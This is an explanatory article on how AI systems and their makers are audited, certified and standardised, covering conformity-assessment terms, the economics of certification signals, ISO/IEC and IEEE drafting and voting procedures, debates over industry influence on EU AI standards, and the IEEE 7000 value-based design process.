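# Certification and outside oversight of AI by standards bodies, government agencies and independent assessors

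## What it means to certify an AI system, and who takes part

In certification and outside oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), people who do not work for an AI company check its products and conduct, and report their findings to those who depend on them. Those taking part include commercial auditors, research groups, government laboratories, regulators and the engineers who write technical standards. Most of the methods are older than AI. Underwriters Laboratories has long certified electrical goods for fire safety, factories hold certificates for quality management, and makers of toys and machinery put a CE mark on their products to state that these meet European Union law. Governments, standards bodies and companies are now adapting these methods to software that can change from week to week and whose behaviour its makers cannot fully predict.

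An employer might buy software to screen CVs. The employer uploads a few thousand job applications, and the software uses a machine-learning model to score each one and give a recruiter a shortlist. The employer cannot easily tell whether the scores reflect ability to do the job, whether the software marks down women or older applicants, or whether the vendor checked either of these before the sale, and a rejected applicant knows even less.

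### The vocabulary

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the US digital-rights group the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), found that people in the field often treat auditing, evaluation and assurance as interchangeable, and so expect different things from the same exercise. Older industries have settled definitions. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish international technical standards, collected them in *Conformity assessment* (2020).

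A standard is a published document that sets out agreed requirements or guidance, and following it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Conformity assessment is any activity that shows whether a product, process, organisation or person meets stated requirements.

An audit is a systematic check of evidence against set criteria. ISO/IEC point out that the criteria have to exist before the audit starts, because otherwise the auditor would not know what evidence to collect. An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, and it need not have a pass mark. Running the CV-screening model on ten thousand invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's name is an evaluation. If a standard requires the vendor to run such tests, keep the results and act on them, checking whether the vendor did so is an audit. Usage varies, however. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage,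 Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" to cover the analysis of organisations as well as models, and reserves "verification" for confirming that a particular claim is true.

Certification is a written statement by an independent body that something meets stated requirements. When a vendor makes this statement about its own product, it is called a declaration. Neither is in itself a legal guarantee. After issuing a certificate, the certification body repeats some of the checks at intervals, a process called surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the holder no longer meets the requirements. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certification body or laboratory is competent and impartial. An accreditation body therefore accredits the certifier and does not deal directly with the product being certified, such as CV-screening software.

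A licence is permission to do something, such as practise medicine. Where the law requires doctors to have a licence, practising without one is an offence, but a product without a certificate can usually stay on sale. A certificate becomes more like a licence when a law makes it a condition of sale.

### Whose check it is

ISO/IEC sort checks by the interest of whoever carries them out. In a first-party check, the vendor does the work itself or hires a consultant to do it under the vendor's control, so an outsider's name on a report doesn't prove the check was independent. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as an employer that tries out the CV-screening software before buying it. ISO/IEC also include consumer groups and regulators that enforce consumer-protection law in this category, since they act on behalf of users. A third-party check,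 which by definition includes all certification, comes from a body that is independent of the vendor and has no user interest in the product.

These categories leave out much of what makes a check independent in practice. Bogen treats independence as a scale and asks who chooses the systems to examine, who chooses the questions, and who decides whether to publish the findings. Few people would consider a firm impartial if it could test only the version the vendor supplied and publish only with the vendor's consent, even if it were legally separate from the vendor.

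Independent assessors also tend to have less access. The vendor's own staff can read the code, training data and internal emails, while outsiders often see only the finished product. Outsiders do bring fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise, as CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have both independence and access, and define the audits they propose by "deep, secure access to non-public information".

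### What there is to check

Buyers who see the word "certified" do not always ask what was certified. It may be an organisation, in which case the assessor usually examines its management system, meaning the policies, roles, procedures and records it uses to run an area of its work. ISO/IEC 42001 is the standard for AI management systems. The CV-screening vendor could hold a management system certificate because it assigns responsibility for bias testing, schedules the tests and files the results. That is useful to know, but it does not establish that the current version of the software treats applicants fairly.

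A product certificate comes closer to answering the employer's question. It covers the whole tool as sold, including the cut-off score, the recruiter's screen and the instructions for use. The model is only one component, and the vendor may have built on one from a large AI developer. A model that behaves well in a laboratory test can still behave badly in a product that feeds it poor data. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an assessor examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. They also argue that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model (a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time) is fully credible only if someone has audited the frontier model too.

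Individuals can also hold certificates, for instance an engineer who has passed a course in testing for bias. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) reviews seven early programmes and proposals and sees little value in this option, because knowledge of technical methods dates quickly and a trained engineer may still produce a bad system. It rates certifying organisations higher for accuracy because auditors already know how to do it. These ratings are the judgement of four researchers, and the programmes they reviewed were young or not yet running.

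Findings go out of date, whatever is being assessed. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about a frontier system can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it. They propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions change. For the CV-screening vendor, retraining the model would be an obvious example of such a change.

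### From the rule writer to the buyer

A rule writer, which may be a standards body, a legislature or a regulator, first sets the requirements. For CV screening, the rule writer would have to decide what counts as unfair scoring, what tests vendors must run and what records they must keep. The vendor, as the developer, then builds and documents its software to meet those requirements and checks its own work. If it wants a certificate or the law requires one, it applies to an outside assessor, which is any auditor, evaluator or certification body organisationally separate from the developer.

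The assessor reads the vendor's records, interviews its staff and may also run the software on its own test CVs. It reports where the vendor falls short, and the vendor corrects the faults or goes without the certificate. One firm may examine the system and another body may issue the certificate. Cihon and colleagues give the example of a consultancy that assesses an AI system for a government agency, which then certifies it.

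Employers have little means of judging the assessor, so the accreditation body does it for them. It examines whether the certification body has competent auditors, manages its conflicts of interest and works consistently across clients. For certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, it can apply the specific requirements that ISO/IEC (2025) published for the bodies that issue them. Accreditation bodies belong to an international association that arranges for members to recognise one another's work, so an employer in Brazil can rely on a certificate from a body accredited in Britain. Since 1 January 2026 this association has been Global ACI, which took over the roles of two older associations and has members from 142 countries, according to *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI* (2026), an announcement by UKAS, the British accreditation body.

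The people who rely on the result come last in the process. The employer uses it to choose between vendors, and a regulator may use it to decide where to look more closely. Job applicants have the most to lose from a bad tool and usually have no say in which one the employer buys.

In some certification arrangements, no body oversees the auditors. Brundage and colleagues call for an accreditation programme for auditors of frontier AI and a separate body with the power to discipline them.

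### Why an honest seller wants a certificate

The economic argument for certification begins with Akerlof (1970). In *The Market for "Lemons"*, he observed that only the sellers of used cars know which ones are bad, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. Owners of good cars keep them off the market because they cannot get what the cars are worth.

*Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences published for the Nobel prize that Akerlof shared, presents a version of the argument with two levels of quality that applies easily to hiring software. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful CV-screening tool costs its vendor 80 per customer and is worth 100 to an employer, while a careless one costs 30 and is worth 40. Employers who cannot tell them apart will pay no more than the average worth. If half the tools are careless, that average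 is 70, which does not cover the careful vendor's 80. Careful vendors leave, and the price falls to 40 or less. More generally, if λ is the share of careless tools, employers will pay at most 40λ + 100(1 − λ), and careful vendors leave once λ exceeds one third.

In Akerlof's own model, which has a continuous range of qualities, the outcome is worse because no cars are sold. Every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, so both sides could gain from every sale. But at any price p, only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell. The cars on offer are then worth p/2 on average to their owners and three quarters of p to buyers, which is less than the price.

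Akerlof listed several institutions that counter the problem, including guarantees, brand names, licences and educational certificates. A guarantee would do little for CV screening, because the employer may never learn which good applicants the tool rejected. Cihon and colleagues explain why certification suits such cases. Some qualities of an AI system, such as bias, show up only over many observations, and an assessor can collect more of these than a single customer can. Others, such as whether the vendor tested the system before release, can't be seen from outside, so the assessor needs the vendor's internal records. Brundage and colleagues see the same danger among frontier developers, where cautious companies pay for safety work and less cautious ones make similar claims while spending less.

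### When the signal fails

A certificate helps careful vendors only if it costs careless ones more to get. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) works out this condition for education. In its example, a productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and an unproductive worker is worth 1. A unit of education costs the productive worker ½ and the unproductive worker 1. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y units and 1 to everyone else. Unproductive workers stay away if 2 − y is less than 1, and productive workers enrol if 2 − y/2 is more than 1, so any requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the groups. If education cost both groups 1 per unit, no requirement would separate them, because both would enrol if it were below 1 unit and neither would if it were above 1.

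A credible certificate raises the price the CV-screening vendors can charge from 40 to 100. A careful vendor can afford to spend up to 20 on it. A careless vendor that changes nothing will forgo the certificate only if getting it would cost more than 60, counting the fee, the work of faking records and the expected penalty for getting caught. A superficial audit that costs every vendor 15 therefore fails, because they all buy it and employers learn nothing. A demanding audit can also improve the software. If the audit costs less than 10 for a vendor with a careful tool, a careless vendor would earn more by spending the extra 50 to supply such a tool and getting certified than it did by being careless.

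Evidence from older certificates is mixed. Cihon and colleagues cite studies in which companies certified under ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, were more likely to have the practices it calls for, and companies with those practices had better environmental records. These are correlations, and well-run companies may be more likely to apply for certification.

*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) found that sites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, which appeared on many commercial websites, were more likely to be untrustworthy than sites without one. Edelman showed that a seal is informative only if trustworthy sites hold it at a higher rate than untrustworthy ones. He tested TRUSTe's seal using automated safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a firm on whose advisory board he sat. His *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* reported that, across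 more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4% of those with the seal were untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the rest. BBBOnLine, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements, did have some positive value.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed the conclusion, saying that about 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. The reply has some merit, because SiteAdvisor measured practices, such as junk mail, that TRUSTe's rules did not forbid. But the rejection rate covers only the sites that applied, and Edelman's complaint was that the wrong sites were applying. Either way, consumers who took the seal as a general mark of good conduct were mistaken.

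A certificate can also be accurate and still fail its purpose if its criteria are wrong. Cihon and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of failure, and hiring software may already be an example. New York City passed a law in 2021 that requires audits of AI hiring tools, but CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* judges the law's scope too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

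### The mechanisms compared

Existing and proposed schemes differ in whether a company can decline the check and whether a bad result keeps a product off the market. In the European Union, some products need approval from a notified body, an assessor that a member state has designated to check products under EU law. Government institutes that test advanced models work largely by agreement with developers. American proposals for an industry standards authority often model it on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees US stockbrokers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that the funding of such an authority and its right of access to frontier models are still undecided.

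| Mechanism | Who sets the rule | Who checks | Compulsory? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management-system certificate | ISO and IEC | Certification body | No, unless a contract or law requires it | No |
| Ethics certificate from IEEE, the engineers' association | IEEE | Assessors whom IEEE authorises | No | No |
| EU AI Act | EU legislators, with detail from European standards bodies | The provider or a notified body, depending on the product | Yes, for high-risk systems | Yes, within the EU |
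| US medical-device review | Congress and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | FDA | Yes, for many AI medical devices | Yes |
| Chinese chatbot approval | Chinese internet regulators | The provider, then the regulators | Yes, for services open to the public | Yes |
| Government testing institute | The institute and the developer, by agreement | The institute | Mostly no | Generally no |
| Audit required by law | Legislature | Independent auditor | Yes | Usually no, though a law can forbid use without an audit |
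| Assessor whom the company invites | The company and the assessor, by contract | The assessor | No | No; the company decides |
| Industry standards authority (proposed) | An industry-funded body, perhaps under a public regulator | That body or assessors it approves | Undecided | Undecided |

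## How ISO, IEC and IEEE write AI standards, and how the standards come into use

The committee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 wrote ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. JTC 1 is the joint technical committee through which ISO and IEC write standards for information technology, and SC 42 is its subcommittee on AI. SC 42's members are national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution (BSI) and Germany's DIN, and each has one vote. A company that wants to influence a standard has to join its national body and argue its case there.

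### The ISO and IEC committee on AI

JTC 1 decided to create SC 42 at a meeting in Vladivostok in 2017, and SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024), the committee added societal concerns to its programme of work at the Beijing meeting, after comments from ISO's management board. ANSI, the American national standards body, runs the secretariat. Wael William Diab of the United States has chaired the committee from the start, and ISO lists his term as ending at the end of 2027.

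By ISO's count, the committee had six published standards and 31 participating members in December 2020. Participating members are national bodies that commit to contributing and voting. By September 2024 the committee had published 32 standards, had 44 projects under way and drew on more than 800 experts. It had 25 observing members and either 40 or 45 participating ones (its plan gives both figures). Five working groups do most of the drafting.

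| Working group | Subject | Examples of its work |
|---|---|---|
| WG 1 | Foundations | ISO/IEC 22989 on concepts and terminology; ISO/IEC 42001 on management systems |
| WG 2 | Data | ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality |
| WG 3 | Trustworthiness | ISO/IEC 24029-2 on the robustness of neural networks |
| WG 4 | Use cases and applications | ISO/IEC 5338 on the life cycle of an AI system; a catalogue of more than 185 use cases |
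| WG 5 | Computational methods | ISO/IEC 5392 on knowledge engineering |

SC 42 also shares groups with other committees on topics such as software testing, health informatics, and the safety of machinery and control systems that contain AI.

These documents differ in how much they require. Requirements use the word "shall" and recommendations use "should", and an auditor can fail a company only on a requirement. A catalogue of use cases contains no requirements. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, cites an anonymous expert who sits on both SC 42 and its European counterpart. The expert said that lobbying by technology companies had often kept ISO/IEC texts at the level of recommendations, because requirements cost industry money. Companies can also have better reasons for preferring recommendations, such as the lack of an agreed way to measure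 bias.

### From proposal to publication

A project begins when a national body or the committee itself proposes a new standard. The participating members vote on whether to take it on, and enough of them must promise experts to do the work. A working group of experts nominated by national bodies then writes a draft. At this stage the experts speak for themselves rather than for those bodies, and the group's convenor judges when they have reached consensus. ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition from any important interest, so it doesn't require unanimity.

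The draft next goes to the whole committee for comment, and after revision it becomes a Draft International Standard. National bodies have twelve weeks to vote on it and submit comments. Each consults a "mirror committee" of interested people in its own country. Britain's is a BSI committee called ART/1. The working group deals with the comments and usually prepares a final draft, on which the national bodies vote again. At that stage they can only accept or reject the text, apart from editorial corrections. If it passes, ISO and IEC publish it and review it at least every five years.

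ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that certify AI management systems, went through all of these stages. It reached early milestones on 27 January and 25 October 2023. Genorma's *ISO/IEC DIS 42006* records that the draft cleared its ballot and moved to the final-draft stage on 17 October 2024. ISO/IEC published the standard in July 2025, about two and a half years after the first milestone and some nineteen months after ISO/IEC 42001. The first certification bodies to audit companies against 42001 therefore had no finished standard for how to do so.

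AI changes enough in two and a half years that a standard naming particular tests or pass marks could be obsolete on publication. Committees therefore tend to standardise procedures. For instance, a standard might require the CV-screening vendor to test for bias and record the results, but set no limit on how much bias is acceptable. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the European AI committee, told Corporate Europe Observatory that this focus on process makes it harder to enforce an outcome.

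### How the votes work

Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the two organisations' rule book, a draft is approved if at least two thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons are not counted.

Suppose 24 national bodies, all participating members, vote on a draft standard for CV-screening software, with 17 in favour and 7 against. The draft fails even though 71% voted in favour, more than the required two thirds, because 29% voted against and the limit is a quarter. It would have passed if one of the 7 had voted in favour, since 6 out of 24 is exactly a quarter.

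The two-thirds condition matters only when national bodies other than participating members also vote. If only participating members vote, a draft with no more than a quarter of the votes against it already has at least three quarters in favour. When other bodies vote too, the condition stops countries that did not work on the draft from outvoting those that did. Suppose participating members vote 15 to 9 in favour and another 16 bodies all vote in favour. Only 9 of the 40 votes (22.5%) are against, but the draft fails because only 62.5% of participating members support it.

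IEEE, the engineers' association, has no national delegations. In some projects individuals vote, and in others the voters are "entities", meaning companies, universities, government agencies and other organisations with one vote each. IEEE forms a balloting group for each standard and sorts its members by interest, such as producer or user, so that no single interest dominates. For the standard to pass, at least 75% of the group must return a ballot, and at least 75% of those who vote yes or no must vote yes. In a group of 100 where 75 people reply and 5 of them abstain, 53 yes votes are enough. The drafters must try to resolve the objections of those who voted no, and if they change the text, the group sees it again.

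The approval thresholds are similar, but companies influence the votes in different ways. At ISO and IEC, a multinational with offices in ten countries can join ten mirror committees and try to sway ten national votes. In an IEEE entity project, it has one vote. In an IEEE individual project, several of its engineers may vote, but IEEE requires participants to declare who employs or pays them, so others can at least see the connection.

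### How a voluntary document gains force

A published standard usually gains force in stages, often starting with national adoption. The British entry for the draft of ISO/IEC 42006 is labelled "BS EN ISO/IEC 42006", where BS stands for a British standard and EN for a European one. The two European bodies are CEN, which covers most subjects, and CENELEC, which covers electrical technology. When they adopt a standard, their national members must adopt it too and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. Corporate Europe Observatory cites a December 2023 CEN-CENELEC report in which 35% of CEN's standards were adopted directly from ISO and 81% of CENELEC's were adopted from IEC.

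Buyers can make a standard binding without legislation. A city government buying CV-screening software, for example, can require bidders to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. If the contract includes that requirement, a vendor that loses its certificate is in breach. The vendor may in turn impose the same condition on the company that supplies its model. Insurers and courts can add to the pressure to comply if they treat a published standard as a measure of reasonable care.

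A law can go further and refer to the standard. Some laws require companies to follow it. Under others, like the EU's, companies can meet the legal requirements in another way, but those that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to meet them. Most companies will probably follow the standard because that is the safest route.

Trade law also gives international standards an advantage over national ones. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that regulates a product must base its rules on any relevant international standards, unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate for its purpose. Rules that follow an international standard are presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. In 2002, Peru used the agreement to defeat an EU regulation that reserved the name "sardines" for one European species, because an international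 food standard let other species carry the name with a qualifier. A country that wrote its own technical rules for AI in imported machines could face a similar challenge. But the agreement covers goods, and it is unsettled whether it applies to software supplied over the internet.

The agreement has no list of approved standards bodies, but in 2000 WTO members agreed on principles that international standard-setting should follow, including transparency, openness, impartiality and attention to the needs of developing countries. Who takes part in a committee therefore affects how strong the case is for treating its standards as international.

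### Attempts to speed up the drafting

In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a pilot project to make AI standards faster to write and open to more people. It had heard repeatedly that standards were too slow and drew on too narrow a range of expertise. These problems are hard to solve together, because each additional participant brings more comments for the drafters to resolve.

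NIST does the early drafting of some AI standards itself, in public. It asks the public which topics to cover, publishes an outline for each topic it selects, collects comments by email and at listening sessions, and turns them into a full text called a "zero draft". After further rounds of comment, it submits the text to a standards body as a proposal. Someone who cannot spend years on a committee can thus influence the starting text with one email, though the committee can still change any of it.

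NIST chose documentation as one topic and testing and evaluation as the other. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), the first full zero draft, lists what developers should or could disclose about their models and datasets. NIST released it in July 2026, sixteen months after the project began, and took comments until 16 September. For testing and evaluation, NIST had published only an outline by the end of July. The full draft will provide a general framework and will not prescribe particular test methods.

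At that point NIST had not submitted a zero draft to a standards body, so it had not shown that the project saves time. If the documentation draft entered the formal process at the end of 2026 and took as long as ISO/IEC 42006 did, the standard would appear in mid-2029. The pilot will have succeeded if committees finish work on a well-prepared text much faster than that.

European standards bodies have tried cutting steps. CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is writing the harmonised standards for the EU AI Act and has fallen behind schedule. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that in October 2025 the two bodies allowed drafts that pass their public enquiry to be published without a formal vote. They also asked JTC 21 to form small drafting groups of experts who were already active. Small groups may well save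 time, but choosing members this way favours people who could already afford to take part. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed wider changes to cut the average time for a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

### Who sits on the committees

JTC 21 has drawn the most scrutiny because its standards will have legal effect. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of its members, and their code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about who else attended or whom they work for. So Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, compiled its own list. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee in their profiles, added people named in others' posts, and found a few more in sources such as conference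 biographies.

Of the 143 people it identified, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks and 13 (9%) from civil society. The other 29 were in none of these groups. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies and almost a quarter for American ones. Most European companies had one representative, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

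The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that more than 200 experts were involved, so the list is incomplete. The group saw no reason to suspect bias in who advertises their membership. That seems doubtful, because a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has more to gain from mentioning the committee on LinkedIn than a civil servant does. If the committee had 200 members and none of those missing from the list came from industry, companies and consultancies would make up 39% of it.

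The European Commission later cited a different result, from a questionnaire that a task group within JTC 21 sent to members in March 2025. According to the Commission, the answers show that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. Two months before the questionnaire, the Commission had written to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority. Some of the difference may come from the categories, since a self-employed consultant could count as an independent in the questionnaire and as industry in the LinkedIn study. The results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission gave neither the number of replies nor the size of each group. It holds no official statistics. Neither the questionnaire nor the LinkedIn study settles whether industry has a majority.

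Better evidence comes from the few national bodies that publish the membership of their mirror committees, where countries decide how to vote. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the French committee, with 18% from research and 4% from civil society. Of the British committee's 89 members, over half came from industry, about one in five were academics, and two represented civil society. The Dutch committee listed 52 members, 30 of them from industry.

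Even these figures count everyone on the list equally, though an officer of one national committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the text. Most of the experts who contributed to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) saw prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation by civil society, including the time it takes. One non-profit participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that just getting access to the documents took nine months. Large companies can send people to several countries' committees. Another expert recalled people from seven countries voicing much the same opinion, which looked like consensus until it emerged that they "all have the same line manager".

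There is less evidence about who takes part at the international level. The most recent breakdown of ISO participants that Corporate Europe Observatory could find dates from 2004 and covers ISO as a whole. Industry and consultants made up half of participants, academics and researchers less than a tenth, and non-governmental organisations 3%. Corporate Europe Observatory had no such breakdown for SC 42, but it reported that the committee's chair was the vice president of Huawei's research and development arm and that many working groups had convenors from companies, including Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia. Outside organisations can follow the committee as "liaisons", which see documents and comment but do not vote. ISO lists Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law among the liaisons.

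ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 reports that more than a third of its member national bodies come from developing countries. However, a national body can be a member without sending anyone to the working groups that draft the standards.

China does send people to help draft international AI standards. People's Daily Online's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports the Chinese market regulator's claim that the country has led work on 78 such standards, 29 foundational and 49 for particular sectors. The count is the regulator's own, but it suggests how much influence a government can gain by organising its companies and research institutes to draft standards.

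### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. CEN and CENELEC are private associations, so the complaint was against the Commission, which had requested the AI standards and will decide whether to give them legal effect. The group relied on rulings by the EU's Court of Justice that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public has a right to see them. It argued that the drafting should be open too. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name the clients they represent, release minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests. The Commission already applies similar rules to the expert groups that advise it on legislation.

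The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. The Commission replied that it could not publish the experts' affiliations because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. It considered that drafts and minutes are not law, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It also opposed applying the rules for expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, because that condition would exclude every company that makes AI systems.

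Anjinho was not fully satisfied. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the Court had ruled only on finished standards and had left open whether the public should also see minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss the legal means the Commission had to demand more openness.

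The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records her decision of 25 November 2026, in which she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to involve more of civil society. She also encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made non-binding suggestions on how to do so. The inquiry concerned the Commission's conduct, so the decision does not establish whether industry dominates JTC 21.

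### Expertise and capture

Critics accuse industry of capturing the committees, meaning that the companies subject to the rules control how they are written. Karen Yeung, a professor at the University of Birmingham, and her co-author Shaw argue that well-resourced companies can shape standards to suit their commercial interests and so weaken the protection of the people affected, according to the university's summary, *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*.

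The European Commission defends a large role for industry. It argues that turning a legal requirement into a technical specification takes detailed knowledge of how AI systems work, and that the companies building them hold much of that knowledge. Companies are also the main users of the standards, which can protect people only if engineers can apply them. The Commission adds that other interests have real influence. EU law gives organisations representing small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental groups a place in the process, though without a vote. For work on all kinds of standards, not just those for AI, the EU pays the small-business organisation an average of €1.65 million a year, the consumer organisation €1.37 million and the trade unions €366,000. The small-business organisation also leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management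 and conformity assessment.

The argument from expertise is strong for technical questions but weak for ethical ones. An engineer at a CV-screening company probably knows better than a trade union official how to measure whether the software scores men and women differently. But how large a difference is acceptable is a question about fairness, and the engineer's employer has a financial interest in the answer. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation accepts the use of standards for technical detail but objects to letting private organisations make decisions about fundamental rights.

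The effect of a committee's make-up on what it writes is harder to show. The clearest example is the word "risk", which in ISO/IEC 42001 means risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights. An expert on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that the ISO/IEC definition would have let companies weigh harm to people against profit, and that nobody in SC 42 had challenged it until the European work began. This supports the critics' view that a narrow group can overlook a problem that outsiders would notice. However, ISO's other management standards had long defined risk in the same way, so AI companies may not have been the cause. JTC 21 also decided to write a separate text on quality management, even though companies had pushed for 42001, and the Commission judged 42001 unsuitable for that part of the Act. Industry's numbers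 did not decide the outcome in JTC 21, where, unlike in SC 42, a law set the aim and a public authority had to approve the result.

Yeung and Shaw would go further and have the Commission preside over standards that provoke serious political disagreement, using "common specifications", technical rules that it adopts itself. The AI Act allows common specifications as a fallback. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to use them for now but would reconsider if the finished standards fell short.

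## IEEE's attempt to standardise and certify AI ethics

IEEE took up the ethics of AI before ISO and IEC had a committee on the subject. In 2016 it set up the Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, which has since brought together more than 700 experts, according to the IEEE Standards Association's web page *Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (AIS)*. The initiative's best-known work is *Ethically Aligned Design*, a long set of principles and recommendations that came out in draft in 2016 and 2017 and as a first edition in 2019. The principles include respect for human rights, well-being, transparency, accountability and awareness of misuse. Few developers would object to these, but a CV-screening vendor cannot learn from them what to build or how to convince an employer that it has built it.

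IEEE tried to fill this gap with a series of standards numbered from 7000, each on one problem, such as data privacy or employers' use of staff data. *Ethical Assurance of Technology through Standardisation & Certification* (Hessami, 2024) listed fifteen documents in the series, six with a year of approval and eight still in draft.

IEEE also wanted a mark that consumers could recognise. In October 2018 it announced the Ethics Certification Program for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, now called CertifAIEd. Smith reported in *IEEE Program Tackles Challenges of Ethics in Automation* that the partners included the consultancy Accenture, Finland's Ministry of Finance and the city of Vienna.

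### IEEE 7000 step by step

IEEE 7000 sets out a process for dealing with ethical concerns while a system is being designed. IEEE approved it in June 2021, after the working group had replied to more than a thousand comments from three ballots (Technology and Society, *What to Expect From IEEE 7000*). ISO and IEC adopted it in November 2022, and ISO (2022) lists it as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000.

IEEE 7000 requires each company to find out which values matter for its own system, rather than prescribing a list. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) explains how. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the standard's working group and Winkler was a member. Before the work starts, top executives must commit to ethical values and set aside enough time and money. The company also appoints a "Value Lead", who understands both moral philosophy and engineering, to guide the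 discussions.

The team then describes what the system does, where its data go and which outside services it depends on. For the CV-screening vendor, these services would include the company that supplies its model and the job sites that pass on applications. The team also has to imagine the system in wide use. If one employer's tool penalises career breaks, an applicant can try elsewhere, but if most employers in a city use the same tool, the applicant may get no interviews.

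Next, the team identifies the stakeholders. Direct stakeholders buy or use the system, like employers and recruiters. Indirect stakeholders feel its effects without operating it, like the applicants whom it scores. Representatives of both groups, including critics of the system, then answer three questions, each drawn from a tradition in moral philosophy:

- Utilitarianism: what good and bad consequences would follow if many people used the system? Employers would save time, but some able people with unusual careers might never get a hearing.
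- Virtue ethics: how would long use affect people's character? Recruiters might stop exercising judgement, and applicants might learn to write for the software.
- Duty ethics: which principles do the participants consider important enough to preserve throughout society? Some might say that nobody should lose a chance of a job before a person has read the application.

The standard encourages a fourth question where the local culture has its own ethical tradition.

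Spiekermann and Winkler (2020), in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, tried these questions on a start-up that planned to offer medical consultations by video. Its business plan had mentioned 12 values, such as efficiency and convenience. The stakeholder representatives came up with 253 possible benefits and 214 possible harms. For example, they foresaw patients lying to get a sick note and doctors becoming dishonest because the service ranked them against one another.

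Nobody can design for 467 separate concerns, so the Value Lead groups them under "core values" (14 for the start-up). A core value, such as privacy, is something people want for its own sake. Under each one, the Value Lead lists the specific ways the system could promote or undermine it, and adds any that the stakeholders missed but the law or the philosophical literature recognises.

Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values. Among other things, they must consider whether stakeholders agree that the system is good for society, whether it uses people merely as a means, and whether the company's leaders can personally accept responsibility for the ranking. They also consider existing ethical guidelines and the law.

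Finally, the team turns the values into "ethical value requirements", which should be specific enough to test. It asks what could prevent the system from meeting each requirement, and designs a control against each threat. It records the whole chain, with numbered links, in a "Value Register". Part of the register for the CV-screening tool might look like this, with invented figures:

| Core value | What it means here | Ethical value requirement | Threat | Control |
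|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Career breaks do not count against applicants | Two CVs that differ only in a break of up to two years score within 2 points of each other, out of 100 | Past hiring decisions favoured unbroken careers | The vendor tests paired CVs before every release |
| Human judgement | A person considers borderline cases | A recruiter reads every CV within 10 points of the cut-off | Busy recruiters skip the reading | The software holds back the shortlist until the recruiter has opened these CVs |
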